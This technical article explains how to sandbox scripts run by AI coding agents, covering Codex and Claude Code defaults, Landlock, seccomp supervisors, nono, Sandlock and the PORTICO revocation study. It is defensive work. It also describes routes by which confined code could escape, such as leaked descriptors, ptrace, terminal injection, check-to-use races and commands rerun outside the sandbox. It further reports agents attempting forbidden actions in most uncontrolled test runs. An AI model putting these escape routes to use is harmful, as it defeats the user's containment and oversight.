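Codex's preferred Windows sandbox adds separate user accounts. Wiesen's team needed them because Windows Firewall can block a particular user's traffic but can't filter by an invented SID. The setup program, which needs an administrator's approval, grants these accounts read access to Ana's profile folder and other common folders, because the team wanted the sandbox to read as widely as the user. By default, the accounts couldn't read her profile, which would have kept her files more private.

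AppContainer, Windows's own sandbox for applications, restricts reading as well. A process in an AppContainer has an extra identity, and it can open a file only if the file's access list grants the requested access to that identity or a group it belongs to. Wiesen rejected AppContainer for Codex because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may run Git, a package manager or any other tool. This objection is weaker for one Python script with two known folders. Landstrip uses a strict form of AppContainer on Windows, with an explicit list of readable paths. It creates a new identity for each run, adds it to the access lists and removes the entries when the program and its child processes have finished.

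Wiesen also considered integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To let Codex write to the workspace, the team would have had to mark the workspace as low-integrity, which would have let every other low-integrity process on the machine write there too. Cursor avoids these choices by running its Linux sandbox in WSL2, which provides a Linux kernel on Windows. Zed, another code editor, also uses WSL and does not sandbox other shells on Windows.

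### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex and Claude Code use these mechanisms to confine the commands that their models run, including Python scripts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation from the second half of 2026 gives these defaults:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | yes | no |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux and WSL2 | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter for sockets |
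| Windows without WSL2 | restricted tokens and access lists, with separate accounts if possible | no sandbox |
| Commands can read | almost everything | almost everything |
| Commands can write | the workspace and temporary folders | the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Protected inside the workspace | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, editor settings, and `hooks` and `config` in `.git` |
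| If the sandbox can't start | refuses rules it can't enforce, but may use a weaker sandbox on Windows | runs commands without one |

With these defaults, both products would stop a script from overwriting Ana's tax return once the sandbox is on, but on her Linux laptop neither would stop it from reading her SSH key. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user blocks them, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to deny. Both products also limit network access, which makes it harder for a script to send out a stolen key.

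Ana can restrict reading in either product. In Codex, she would start from the built-in profile for workspace editing and change what it can read:

```toml
default_permissions = "plotting"

[permissions.plotting]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.plotting.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/sales" = "read"
```

`:root` is the whole file system, and `:minimal` is a set of paths that common tools need. More specific entries override general ones, so the script can read `sales` despite the general denial. OpenAI still labels these profiles as beta, and Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything regardless of the settings, possibly because Codex ignores the profiles if the older setting `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file it loads. Ana should test the restrictions by having Codex run a command that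 opens a harmless file outside the permitted folders.

The equivalent settings for Claude Code also have to turn the sandbox on:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/sales", "~/results"]
    }
  }
}
```

These settings cover only the commands that Claude runs. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs, such as hooks, run with Ana's full access. To confine those too, she would have to run Claude Code itself inside a sandbox or a container.

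Both products protect some folders inside the workspace because other programs later run or trust what is in them. Codex makes the whole of `.git` read-only, so a sandboxed command can't make a Git commit. Claude Code normally protects only `hooks` and `config` there, so commits still work. It also protects other paths, including `.bashrc`, `.vscode` and the files that define its own permissions. A rule that grants write access to the surrounding folder does not lift the protection.

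The products differ most when the sandbox is unavailable. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux, it uses the installed `bwrap` or, if there is none, a bundled helper, and it warns at startup if the helper can't create a user namespace. On some systems it can still fall back to Landlock, but it refuses policies that this fallback can't express. On Windows, if the full setup fails, Codex may switch to the sandbox without separate accounts, which keeps the write limits but weakens the network limits.

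By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required program is missing or the system is unsupported. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit instead. Even when the sandbox works, Claude may try to rerun a failed command outside it, and an existing permission rule can approve this without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these reruns. Both settings should be used for untrusted code, and Python should not be in `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

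## Whether a restriction can be undone

A restriction is irreversible if the confined process and its children can't remove or loosen it. Landlock's restrictions are irreversible for files that a process opens by path, but a confined process can still gain access to files in other ways. When Claude Code reruns a failed command outside its sandbox, it starts a second process without the restrictions rather than lifting them from the first. Claude Code can do this because it runs outside the sandbox itself, but the confined script can't.

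### Why access by path can only shrink

Landlock's three system calls create a ruleset, add a rule to it and enforce the ruleset. None of them removes a layer of restrictions from a process. Salaün writes that once a thread has restricted itself, it can only add more restrictions.

Suppose that every file stays where it is, and let a request be a file together with the rights that the process needs on it. Let *Lᵢ* be the set of requests that layer *i* permits. The kernel allows a request only if every layer permits it, so after *n* layers the set of permitted requests is

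*Pₙ* = *L₁* ∩ *L₂* ∩ … ∩ *Lₙ*

Adding another layer gives *Pₙ₊₁* = *Pₙ* ∩ *Lₙ₊₁*, which is always a subset of *Pₙ*. If Ana's script enforced a ruleset granting every right on the whole file system, the result would still be *Pₙ*.

The argument requires the old layers to stay the same. When a process enforces a ruleset, the kernel combines it with the process's existing layers into a new object called a domain, which never changes. If the launcher forgot to close the ruleset's descriptor, the script might still be able to add rules to the ruleset, but Salaün explains that this would not affect any domain.

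The argument also depends on the script being unable to rearrange the directory tree. If the script could move Ana's SSH key into `sales`, it could read the key. Landlock prevents this by refusing moves that add rights. It also stops a process with file restrictions from mounting anything or replacing the root directory of its mount namespace.

### Children, new programs and privileged programs

A confined process could still get around its restrictions if it could start or control a less restricted process. Landlock prevents this in several ways.

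Every thread or process that a confined thread creates starts in the same domain, but those it created before it was confined do not. If Ana's launcher starts a helper program and then restricts itself, the helper keeps all of Ana's access. The launcher should restrict itself before starting the helper, or make sure that the script can't send instructions to the helper.

The domain also stays in place when a process loads a new program, which is why Ana's launcher can restrict itself and then start Python. The kernel stores the domain with the process's user ID and other credentials, so the new program doesn't need to support Landlock.

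With `no_new_privs` on, the script can still run programs such as `sudo`, but the kernel doesn't grant them extra privileges. Child processes inherit the setting, and no process can turn it off. A script that became root would still be in its Landlock domain, but it could take actions that Landlock doesn't restrict, such as loading code into the kernel.

`no_new_privs` doesn't stop a process from creating a user namespace and using root's privileges inside it, as bubblewrap does. The Landlock domain still applies there, and the kernel still refuses mounts, so the script can't open any more of Ana's files. But the privileges let it use more of the kernel's code, which may contain bugs. Version 12 of Landlock can restrict creating namespaces and using these privileges.

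The script might also try to control a program that is already running. Ana's text editor runs under her user ID and has no Landlock restrictions. Debuggers use the system call `ptrace` to read and change another process's memory. If the script could do this to the editor, it could make the editor open the SSH key. Landlock lets a confined process use `ptrace` only on processes in its own domain or a nested one, and those processes can't have more access than it does. Landlock applies this limit without the launcher requesting it, and the same limit protects the files in `/proc` that expose another process's memory and descriptors.

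### Capsicum, unveil and Seatbelt

The other systems differ in when a restriction becomes irreversible and whether it survives the loading of a new program:

| Mechanism | Irreversible after | When the process loads a new program |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | `landlock_restrict_self` succeeds | the restriction stays |
| Capsicum | `cap_enter()` succeeds | the restriction stays |
| `unveil` | `unveil(NULL, NULL)` locks the list | the kernel discards the list by default |
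| Seatbelt | the process applies a profile | the restriction stays |

A process in Capsicum's capability mode has no access by global path, so that access cannot be restricted further. According to the manual page *Capsicum(4) lightweight OS capability and sandbox framework*, the process can use only what it reaches through its descriptors and its memory.

On OpenBSD, a process can keep calling `unveil` to expose more paths until it locks the list. A script that is allowed to run other programs can still get around a locked list by starting a second copy of Python, which doesn't inherit the list unless the launcher has used `pledge` to preserve it.

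The evidence for Seatbelt is less direct. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about the open-source agent sandbox nono, reports that Landlock and Seatbelt restrictions both last for the life of the process. Nono's developers also write in its documentation that nobody can lift the restrictions. Neither source comes from Apple, so a launcher's tests on each new macOS version should also check that Seatbelt restrictions can't be lifted.

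### Files opened before enforcement

Landlock, Capsicum and Seatbelt all leave already-open file descriptors usable. Suppose the agent runtime has opened a settings file containing an API key, and Python inherits the descriptor as number 5. The script can read the file with `open(5)`, even though no rule grants access to it. Descriptor numbers are small, so the script can find this one by trying each in turn.

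The launcher can close unneeded descriptors itself, and it can also open files with `O_CLOEXEC`, which makes the kernel close them when the process loads a new program. Loading Python also clears the launcher's memory. However, environment variables normally pass to the new program, so the launcher should remove any passwords and keys from them.

Leaving a descriptor for `/home/ana` open by mistake is much less serious under Landlock than under Capsicum. Under Capsicum, the descriptor would give the script access to everything beneath the directory, within the descriptor's rights. Landlock checks each attempt to open a file through the descriptor against the caller's domain, so the script could list the names in the directory but couldn't open Ana's key.

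If Ana starts the launcher from a command line, Python's standard input, output and error usually all refer to her terminal. Landlock's right for device commands doesn't restrict these descriptors, because it covers only devices that a process opens after enforcement. On older Linux systems, a process can use a terminal command to insert text as if Ana had typed it, and her unconfined shell might then run that text. Current systems normally require administrator privileges for this. Salaün recommends closing inherited terminal descriptors on older systems, or reopening the terminal without the right for device commands. A launcher that only needs to collect the script's output can connect it to pipes instead.

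### Threads

A Landlock domain belongs to a thread, but all threads in a process share memory and file descriptors. If only one thread is restricted, code running in it can change the data or instructions that another thread uses and make that thread open a forbidden file. Salaün therefore advises against treating threads as security boundaries.

Ana's launcher has only one thread when it restricts itself, so every thread Python later creates inherits the domain. Restricting a program that is already running several threads is harder. Go programs, for example, have several threads before their main function starts. Go developers used a library that signaled every thread to make it call Landlock separately. This left the threads in different domains, which caused problems once Landlock could block signals between domains.

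Version 8 of Landlock added the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC`, which restricts the whole process at once. The kernel pauses the other threads and keeps checking for new ones until it finds none. It then changes the domain of every thread or, if something fails, of none. Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 0/3] Landlock multithreaded enforcement*, accepted this design for Linux 7.0. On older kernels, a program should restrict itself before it creates any threads. Some Python libraries create threads on import, which is a good reason to restrict a Python program before Python starts.

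The flag gives every thread the caller's domain, even if the threads already had different restrictions. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC 1/2] landlock*, wanted the call to fail in that case, but the later version by Noack (2025), in *[PATCH v2 1/2] landlock*, adopted the behavior the kernel still has.

As a result, one thread's access can grow. Suppose thread A may use `sales` and `results`, while thread B has restricted itself to `sales`. If A uses the flag to enforce a ruleset that blocks writing everywhere, B receives A's domain with the new layer, so B can read `results` again.

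This doesn't increase what the process as a whole can do. Because threads can act for each other, the process's real access is the union *U* of what its threads may do. After the call, every thread has *P* ∩ *L*, where *P* is what the calling thread was permitted to do and *L* is what the new layer permits. Since *P* is part of *U*, *P* ∩ *L* is too, so an attacker gains no access that the process didn't already have. But if a developer restricts a thread to catch mistakes, a call from a different thread can silently remove that safeguard.

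### Changes from outside and after the script ends

A rule on a directory also covers files added later, so the script can read a payroll file that Ana saves in `sales` while the script is running. An unconfined process can mount another directory beneath `sales`, and the rule then covers the files there too. In both cases, the script can open more of Ana's data even though its list of permitted paths hasn't changed.

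A script can also lose access unexpectedly, because the kernel attaches a rule to the folder itself, not to its name. If a program deletes `sales` and creates a new folder with the same name, the old rule doesn't cover the new folder. Rules on single files break more easily, since many editors save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the original. The script could lose access to its settings file after a single edit. A rule on the file's folder avoids this, provided everything else in the folder is safe to expose.

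A Landlock domain disappears when its last process exits and leaves nothing on disk to clean up. But the files the script wrote remain, and the next program to open them may be unrestricted.

Salaün gives the example of an image viewer with three layers of restrictions, one from the user's login session, one from a sandbox manager and one from the viewer itself. A malicious picture takes control of the viewer. It can't reach the user's other files, but it can plant a second attack in the viewer's cache. The next time the viewer starts, the planted data might take control before the viewer sets up its own layer. That layer would then never exist, but the first two would still apply because other programs set them up.

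Ana should therefore keep the launcher and its policy outside `results`. Otherwise the script could edit the policy and give itself more access on the next run, even though Landlock worked correctly during the first.

### Sixteen layers and no corrections

A thread can have at most 16 Landlock layers, including those it inherits. A call to `landlock_restrict_self` that would add a 17th layer fails with `E2BIG`. The kernel doesn't merge all the layers into a single list of rules, because it has to check each layer correctly and be able to report which one refused a request.

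Normal use rarely comes near the limit of 16 layers. A login session, a sandbox manager and a launcher might add one layer each. The limit matters more for a long-running Python process that adds a layer for each script, because it could handle at most 16. The process would probably stop being useful at the second script, though. If the first layer permits only `sales` and the second only `invoices`, the process can open files in neither. A launcher should start a new child process for each script and restrict only the child.

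The launcher must also refuse to run the script if it gets `E2BIG`. The existing layers would still apply, but they might allow the script much more access than it should have.

The larger practical problem is that nobody can correct a policy on a running process. Suppose Ana's script takes ten minutes to load sales figures, then fails to draw the plot because the policy leaves out a font directory. Landlock doesn't let anyone, even an administrator, add the missing rule while the script is running. Ana has to correct the policy and restart the script, which loses everything it had in memory.

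Ana also can't tighten the policy from outside, because `landlock_restrict_self` applies only to the process that calls it. If she notices that the running script can read payroll data, she can move the data out of the permitted folder or stop the process. Moving the data doesn't help if the script already has the file open or has read it. Stopping the process is safer, but it can't recover data the script has already copied elsewhere.

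It is better to test the script on harmless data first and use the log of refusals to find missing rules than to grant a broad policy, such as access to the whole home directory, as people are tempted to do to avoid restarts. Long-running scripts can also save intermediate results in `results`, so that a restart repeats less work.

### "No API to expand permissions"

The documentation for version 0.74.0 of nono states that after a program applies a sandbox, "there is no API to expand permissions", but the library's overview lists a module for "runtime capability expansion". According to the documentation for version 0.59.0, the confined process requests a file from an unconfined parent. If the parent approves, it opens the file and sends back the descriptor.

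Both descriptions can be correct, because they refer to different kinds of authority:

| | Access by path | Access through descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| When the kernel checks permission to read or write | each time the process opens a file | when somebody opened the file, perhaps outside the sandbox |
| Can the confined process increase it alone? | no | only by opening files that its rules permit |
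| Can an outside process increase it? | not by changing the rules, though it can add files to a permitted directory | yes, by sending a descriptor |

If the parent sends Ana's script a descriptor for a font file outside the permitted folders, the script can read the font through that descriptor, but it still can't open the file by its path. *Pₙ* hasn't grown, although the script can now use one more file.

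The script can't widen the access a file descriptor gives it by passing the descriptor to an unconfined process and getting it back, because the limits Landlock recorded stay with the descriptor. To give the script more access, an outside process has to open the file itself.

nono's claim is therefore right about the confined process acting alone, but too broad as a statement about everything the process may ever reach. If the launcher gives the script no connection to an outside process, its access through descriptors can't grow in this way. If there is a supervisor, the limit depends on which requests the supervisor approves, however strict the Landlock rules are.

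A proposed change to Landlock would also let access by path expand. The Microsoft engineer Wang (2026), in *[RFC] Landlock* suggested giving a layer a second ruleset that a supervisor could edit while the confined process runs. The layer would permit a request if either its fixed ruleset or the supervisor's ruleset allowed it. A supervisor could then add Ana's missing font directory without a restart, and later remove it. Any other layers would still have to permit the request, so the supervisor couldn't override their restrictions.

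Under this design, the confined process still couldn't loosen its own restrictions, as long as it never received the descriptor for editing the supervisor's ruleset. Wang also wants the kernel to stop a process from supervising itself, but wasn't sure how easy that would be. The October 2026 kernel documentation doesn't include the supervisor feature. According to the description of a conference talk by Wang (2026), Linux 7.2 includes the first of the planned extensions, but the supervisor feature is still a proposal.

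## Granting more access at run time through a supervisor

An agent chooses its next step while it works, so nobody can list in advance every file its code will need. For example, Ana's plot may need a font from `/home/ana/.fonts`, which isn't in her policy. The access that code needs can also change within a task. Wang and Zheng give the example of installing a JavaScript package, which requires network access and write access to the project's `node_modules` folder. The tests that run next should not keep either permission.

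A supervisor outside the sandbox can handle such cases as they arise. On Linux, it can intercept ordinary system calls through seccomp.

### How seccomp pauses a system call

Seccomp runs a filter program inside the kernel whenever a confined thread makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, and returns an action, such as allowing the call, making it fail or killing the process. Child processes inherit the filter and can't remove it. For `openat`, the filter can distinguish reading from writing because the flags are a plain number. But the path argument is a pointer to the script's memory, which the filter can't read, so it can't distinguish `march.csv` from the SSH key.

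Since Linux 5.0, a filter can also pass the decision to another process. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange, which for Ana's font would go like this:

1. Before the script starts, its process installs a filter, receives a listening descriptor and gives the supervisor a copy.
2. Matplotlib tries to open the font. The filter returns the notification action, and the kernel pauses the thread without carrying out the call.
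3. The supervisor receives the call's number and arguments, the thread's ID, and a number that identifies this notification.
4. The supervisor reads the path from the script's memory through `/proc`.
5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid. The thread may have died and an unrelated one taken its ID, or a signal may have interrupted the call and left the memory free for other data.
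6. The supervisor replies, and the thread resumes.

The supervisor can reply in three ways. It can refuse, and the script's call returns an error. It can tell the kernel to continue with the original call. Or, on Linux 5.9 or later, it can open the font itself and copy the descriptor into the script's descriptor table. Matplotlib then receives a descriptor number as if its own call had succeeded.

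If the supervisor exits or crashes, any later call that needs its decision fails with "Function not implemented" rather than being allowed.

### Why the supervisor shouldn't approve a path and continue

Approving a request by replying "continue" creates a check-to-use race. The supervisor reads the path from the script's memory and approves it, but the kernel reads the path again when it carries out the call. Another thread in the script can change the path between the two reads, so the kernel may open a file that the supervisor never approved. Checking that the notification is still valid doesn't prevent this, because the same call is still waiting. According to the manual, the notification mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy", and a supervisor should continue a call only if something else would block a harmful version of it.

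The problem is much older than seccomp notification. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) catalogues the mistakes that developers made while building Janus, a sandbox in which a supervisor approved system calls and the kernel then carried them out. Garfinkel calls it an argument race when a call's arguments change in memory after the supervisor approves them. In related races, another process changes a symbolic link or moves a directory after the approval. Janus prevented argument races by copying the arguments into kernel memory before the supervisor examined them, which seccomp does not do. The copying took about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel module.

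Landlock can provide the backstop described in the manual. If the script changes an approved path to that of Ana's SSH key, the call still fails because no Landlock rule covers the key. But Landlock would also block the font, because no rule covers it either. Continuing a call therefore can't extend a script's access beyond its Landlock rules, so the supervisor has to open the file itself.

*Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) describes a sandbox built on this principle. The kernel blocked every direct attempt to open a file. Instead, a library inside the confined program sent each request to a trusted process, which opened the file and returned a descriptor. The trusted process worked from its own copy of the path, so later changes in the program's memory could not affect the request. Reads and writes through the descriptor went straight to the kernel, so only opening a file became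 slower. The kernel part needed just 200 lines of code.

The trusted process then has to interpret paths exactly as the script would. A relative path starts from the script's working directory, not the supervisor's, and `/proc/self` refers to whichever process looks it up. Janus's developers at first got such details wrong. They also kept their own record of what each descriptor referred to, which became incorrect when a program duplicated a descriptor. Nobody noticed this error for several years, although various people had reviewed the code. Garfinkel advises querying the kernel instead of copying its data or logic.

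For a file request, the supervisor can follow this advice by opening the file first and then checking through the kernel which file the descriptor refers to. If the policy permits that file, the supervisor passes the same descriptor to the script. The script can't substitute another file after the check, because the path is not looked up again. The supervisor must not empty or change the file before the check is complete.

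### nono's requests and tool sandboxes

nono combines a permanent Landlock restriction with an unconfined parent process that can open further files. The child sends its requests over a Unix socket. According to nono's documentation for version 0.59.0, the parent passes each one to an "approval backend", a replaceable component that makes the decision.

*nono 0.34.0*, the documentation for an earlier version, lists what a request contains. Ana's font might produce this one:

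| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Path | `/home/ana/.fonts/Lato.ttf` |
| Access | read |
| Reason, in the agent's words | "Matplotlib needs this font for the axis labels" |
| Identifiers | numbers for the request, the process and the session |

The parent grants the request, denies it with a reason, or times out without deciding. The child receives a descriptor only if the parent grants the request.

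The agent's reason for requesting access is useful for diagnosing a failure, but it is a poor basis for approval. If a web page has injected instructions into the model, the reason may be part of the attack. The path and type of access are better evidence, if the parent checks the file it actually opened.

Passing descriptors works well for one file but badly for a folder of fonts. Landlock also checks files opened through a directory descriptor, so the parent would have to open each font separately. Tingmao Wang's proposed editable Landlock rules would avoid this. Wang plans them as the second of three stages, after support for muting log entries and before notifications to the supervisor when Landlock refuses an access.

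nono can also give a tool access that the agent itself never receives. In July 2026, nono's README described a broker that starts tools such as `git` in separate sandboxes, each with its own files, network rules and credentials. In one example, the agent may use GitHub's command-line tool to list and view issues in a single repository, but not to change anything. The tool receives a stand-in for the GitHub token. According to Help Net Security, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real token to approved requests, and the tool's authority expires when the call finishes.

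This is safer than giving the agent the token, which it could use for other purposes. But somebody has to write a policy for each tool, and a tool that runs arbitrary Python needs as much care as the agent's own script.

### Sandlock's division of work

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, published in May 2026, has the kernel enforce rules that can be decided before the program starts. A supervisor makes decisions that depend on something that happens later. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

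| Part | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Landlock | readable and writable paths, TCP ports, and some contact with other processes |
| Seccomp filter | system calls that Sandlock always refuses |
| Supervisor | network destinations, web requests, new programs, process and memory limits, and captured writes |

For a network connection, the supervisor reads the destination once and checks its own copy. It then duplicates the script's socket and makes the connection itself. The kernel never continues the original call, so changing the address in memory has no effect.

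Starting a program is harder, because the call replaces the program in the process that makes it, which the supervisor can't do from outside. The kernel has to continue the original call and read its arguments from memory again after the supervisor has examined them. Sandlock therefore freezes every other thread or process that could change that memory before it examines the arguments. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call.

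A developer can supply a function that Sandlock runs on such events. This one, adapted from Wang and Zheng's example, removes network access when the tests begin:

```python
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("pytest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
    return 0   # allow the program to start
```

It works for a benign build, but a malicious installation script could keep network access by never starting `pytest`. The function also doesn't receive file paths, which Sandlock leaves to Landlock. It can restrict file access further during a run but can't extend it, so it wouldn't solve Ana's font problem.

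Ana could instead split the job into stages, each with its own sandbox, and connect them with a pipe:

```python
reader = Sandbox(fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/home/ana/sales"])
plotter = Sandbox(fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/home/ana/.fonts"])

result = (
    reader.cmd(["cat", "/home/ana/sales/march.csv"])
    | plotter.cmd(["python3", "/usr/local/bin/plot.py"])
).run()
```

The plotting program can open any font, but the only sales figures it can read are those that arrive through the pipe. Wang and Zheng designed these pipelines mainly against prompt injection, which is most dangerous when a single process has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Separate stages can keep these three apart. But Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipe, so an attacker who controls one stage can still send misleading data to the next. The developer also has to divide the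 work so that each stage can still do its job.

Sandlock can make file changes reversible too. The supervisor redirects the script's writes to a separate folder and combines that folder with the originals when the script reads. Afterwards, Ana can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If the script runs `rm -rf` in `results` by mistake, she can discard the deletion. Judging the actual changes is also easier than predicting what a script will do with write access. Sandlock can't reverse network activity, such as data the script has already sent.

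### What Sandlock's tests measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run `/bin/echo` | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
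| Network round trip with 256-byte messages | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The startup time is the median of 20 runs. Sandlock's extra 5 ms is negligible next to the seconds a model may take to write a script. In the network test, the supervisor handled every message at both ends, which added about 35 microseconds to each round trip. That could slow a program that exchanges many small messages, but it matters little for a call to a language model, which takes at least 100 milliseconds.

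The Redis result is of little use for estimating the supervisor's overhead, because that test used Sandlock's default static rules and left nearly all the work to the kernel. Wang and Zheng also report no timing for programs that open many files through the supervisor, as happens when Sandlock captures writes. If each file added the same 35 microseconds, a Python program that opens 500 files during its imports would start about 18 milliseconds later. The actual delay could be longer, since the supervisor has to look in two folders.

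The paper also reports ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its policies. Six involved actions the policy should block: reading and writing outside the permitted folders, connecting to an unlisted host, one pipeline stage reading another's private folder, and exceeding the process and memory limits. The other four involved permitted actions. Sandlock enforced the policy correctly in all ten.

These checks show that the basic rules hold when a program openly tries to break them. None tried to exploit a race, confuse the supervisor about a path or crash it, which are the most likely ways for hostile code to escape. There were also few checks. Even if ten attacks drawn at random from everything an attacker might try had all failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Wang and Zheng chose their checks themselves, so even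 that weak bound doesn't apply. An open contest like the one that found Monty's memory bug would be a better test.

### Taking access away again

Access that a supervisor grants for one step can remain available long after the agent finishes that step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system built to withdraw such access. PORTICO sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and follows a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request, what it may never do, and which events end each grant.

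In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. At first it can use only the file `src/api.py` and its tests. When it needs `src/serialization.py`, it sends a request, and PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract. PORTICO then creates handles, which are temporary references for reading and editing that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the model's list of options and rejects any attempt to reuse them. PORTICO ends or renews a grant based on trusted events, such as a person's approval or the result of tests that PORTICO ran itself, and not on the model's statement that it has finished.

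Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of giving access to an agent that used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. One set of 17 scenarios contained tempting but forbidden resources, and another had 37 coding tasks. The agent attempted each five times:

| Access | Runs with a forbidden action, risky scenarios | Runs that succeeded, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allow list | 82% | 97% |
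| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO without grants | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with grants | 0% | 87% |

The gap between 21% and 87% is good evidence that a narrow policy needs a way to expand. The zeros show only that PORTICO enforced its contracts, not that a developer would write the right ones, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as forbidden.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to read a file again after its grant had ended, while the version without revocation allowed all 10. In a separate write test, PORTICO carried out none of six forbidden writes, while the other version carried out all six. These results follow almost directly from the designs. They confirm that revocation works as specified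 but don't measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access.

No such misuse occurred in tests on real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. All six configurations completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 further combinations of task and model, while a version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and the model sometimes failed to request a new one. Revocation therefore reduced success on ordinary work, and its benefit depends on how often misuse occurs.

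PORTICO can withdraw a handle because every use of it passes through PORTICO. But once a supervisor has passed a file descriptor to Ana's script, the script can duplicate it or give it to a child process, and Linux has no general way to revoke all the copies. The supervisor could keep the descriptor and carry out each read itself, but this would be slower, and ordinary Python libraries wouldn't work without changes. It is usually simpler to run each step in its own process and end that process and any children when the step is finished. Neither method erases data that the script or the model has already read.

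### Approval mistakes and a larger trusted program

A supervisor lets the initial policy be narrow, but each approval could be a mistake. People who see many harmless requests are likely to start approving requests without reading them closely. Fixed rules avoid this for predictable needs, such as read access to fonts. A second model could judge the remaining requests, but an attacker could try to persuade it the same way as the first.

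The supervisor also adds code that has to be correct. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust, and its supervisor interprets requests from hostile programs while running with its user's permissions. If an attacker took control of the supervisor, the script's Landlock rules would no longer protect Ana's files. A supervisor that only opens files can be much smaller than one that also handles web requests, memory limits and captured writes, so developers should leave out the features they don't need.

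Ana can limit the damage from both problems by restricting the supervisor with Landlock before it starts the script. The supervisor's layer might allow access to the system folders, `sales`, `results` and `.fonts`, while the script's own layer leaves out `.fonts`. The supervisor can then open a font for the script, but a careless approval or a bug in its path handling can't make it open the SSH key. Ana has to decide in advance which files the supervisor may ever grant, but that is easier than predicting what each script will need.

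For a single short script, she may not need a supervisor, because she can add the font folder to the policy and run the script again. A supervisor is more useful in a long session, where a restart would lose hours of work or the agent needs different access from one step to the next.

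## Confining a Python program step by step

A short script with predictable needs can run under one fixed policy. Suppose Ana copies her sales figures to `/work/data` on her Linux laptop and creates `/work/out` for the results. The policy should let the agent's script read `/work/data`, write to `/work/out` and use the Python installed under `/usr`, but access nothing else.

The examples use nono-py, which makes nono available to Python programs. Help Net Security reports that nono comes from nolabs, a company co-founded by Luke Hinds, who built the software-signing project Sigstore. Version 0.10.1 of nono-py supports Linux and macOS but not Windows, according to its PyPI documentation, *Python bindings for nono capability-based sandboxing*.

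### The files CPython needs

The hardest part of the policy to write is "use the installed Python". A script that imports Matplotlib opens hundreds of files that it never mentions by name. On a typical Linux system, they are in these places:

| Path | Access | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/python3` | read, execute | Python doesn't start |
| `/lib`, `/lib64` and `/usr/lib`, for shared libraries | read, execute | Python doesn't start, or a native module fails to load |
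| the standard library, such as `/usr/lib/python3.14` | read, list | Python stops at startup because it can't load its `encodings` module |
| the folder of installed packages | read, list | `import matplotlib` fails |
| `/etc/localtime` | read | local times silently appear in UTC |
| a temporary folder | read, write | `tempfile` tries several other folders, then raises an error |
| `/dev/null` | read, write | code that discards a subprocess's output fails |
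| `/dev/shm` | read, write | locks and queues from `multiprocessing` fail |

`/etc/localtime` often needs no rule of its own. On most systems it is a symbolic link into `/usr/share/zoneinfo`, and Landlock checks the file the link leads to, so a rule on `/usr` covers it. In a container where `/etc/localtime` is an ordinary file without its own rule, the times on Ana's plot could be several hours off without any error.

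The error from a failed import can also be misleading. Python lists each library folder and caches the names it finds. If the policy blocks the listing, Python treats the folder as empty and raises `ModuleNotFoundError`, even though the package is installed. A model may then waste several steps trying to reinstall it.

The error is different if Python listed the folder before the restriction began. Python then finds the module's name, fails to open the file and raises `PermissionError`. This can happen long after the script starts. For example, `datetime.strptime` loads a helper module the first time it parses a date. A process that imported `datetime` and then lost access to `/usr` would run normally until it parsed the first date in the sales figures. Keeping the library folders readable for the whole run is therefore simpler.

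Python can report where its own files are:

```python
import sys, sysconfig
paths = sysconfig.get_paths()
print(sys.executable, sys.base_prefix)
print(paths["stdlib"], paths["purelib"], paths["platlib"])
```

In a virtual environment, the packages are in the environment's folder but the standard library stays with the original Python, so the policy must allow access to both. Tools such as uv and pyenv usually install Python inside the home directory. If Ana uses one of them, she should grant access to the folder for that Python version, not to all of `/home/ana`.

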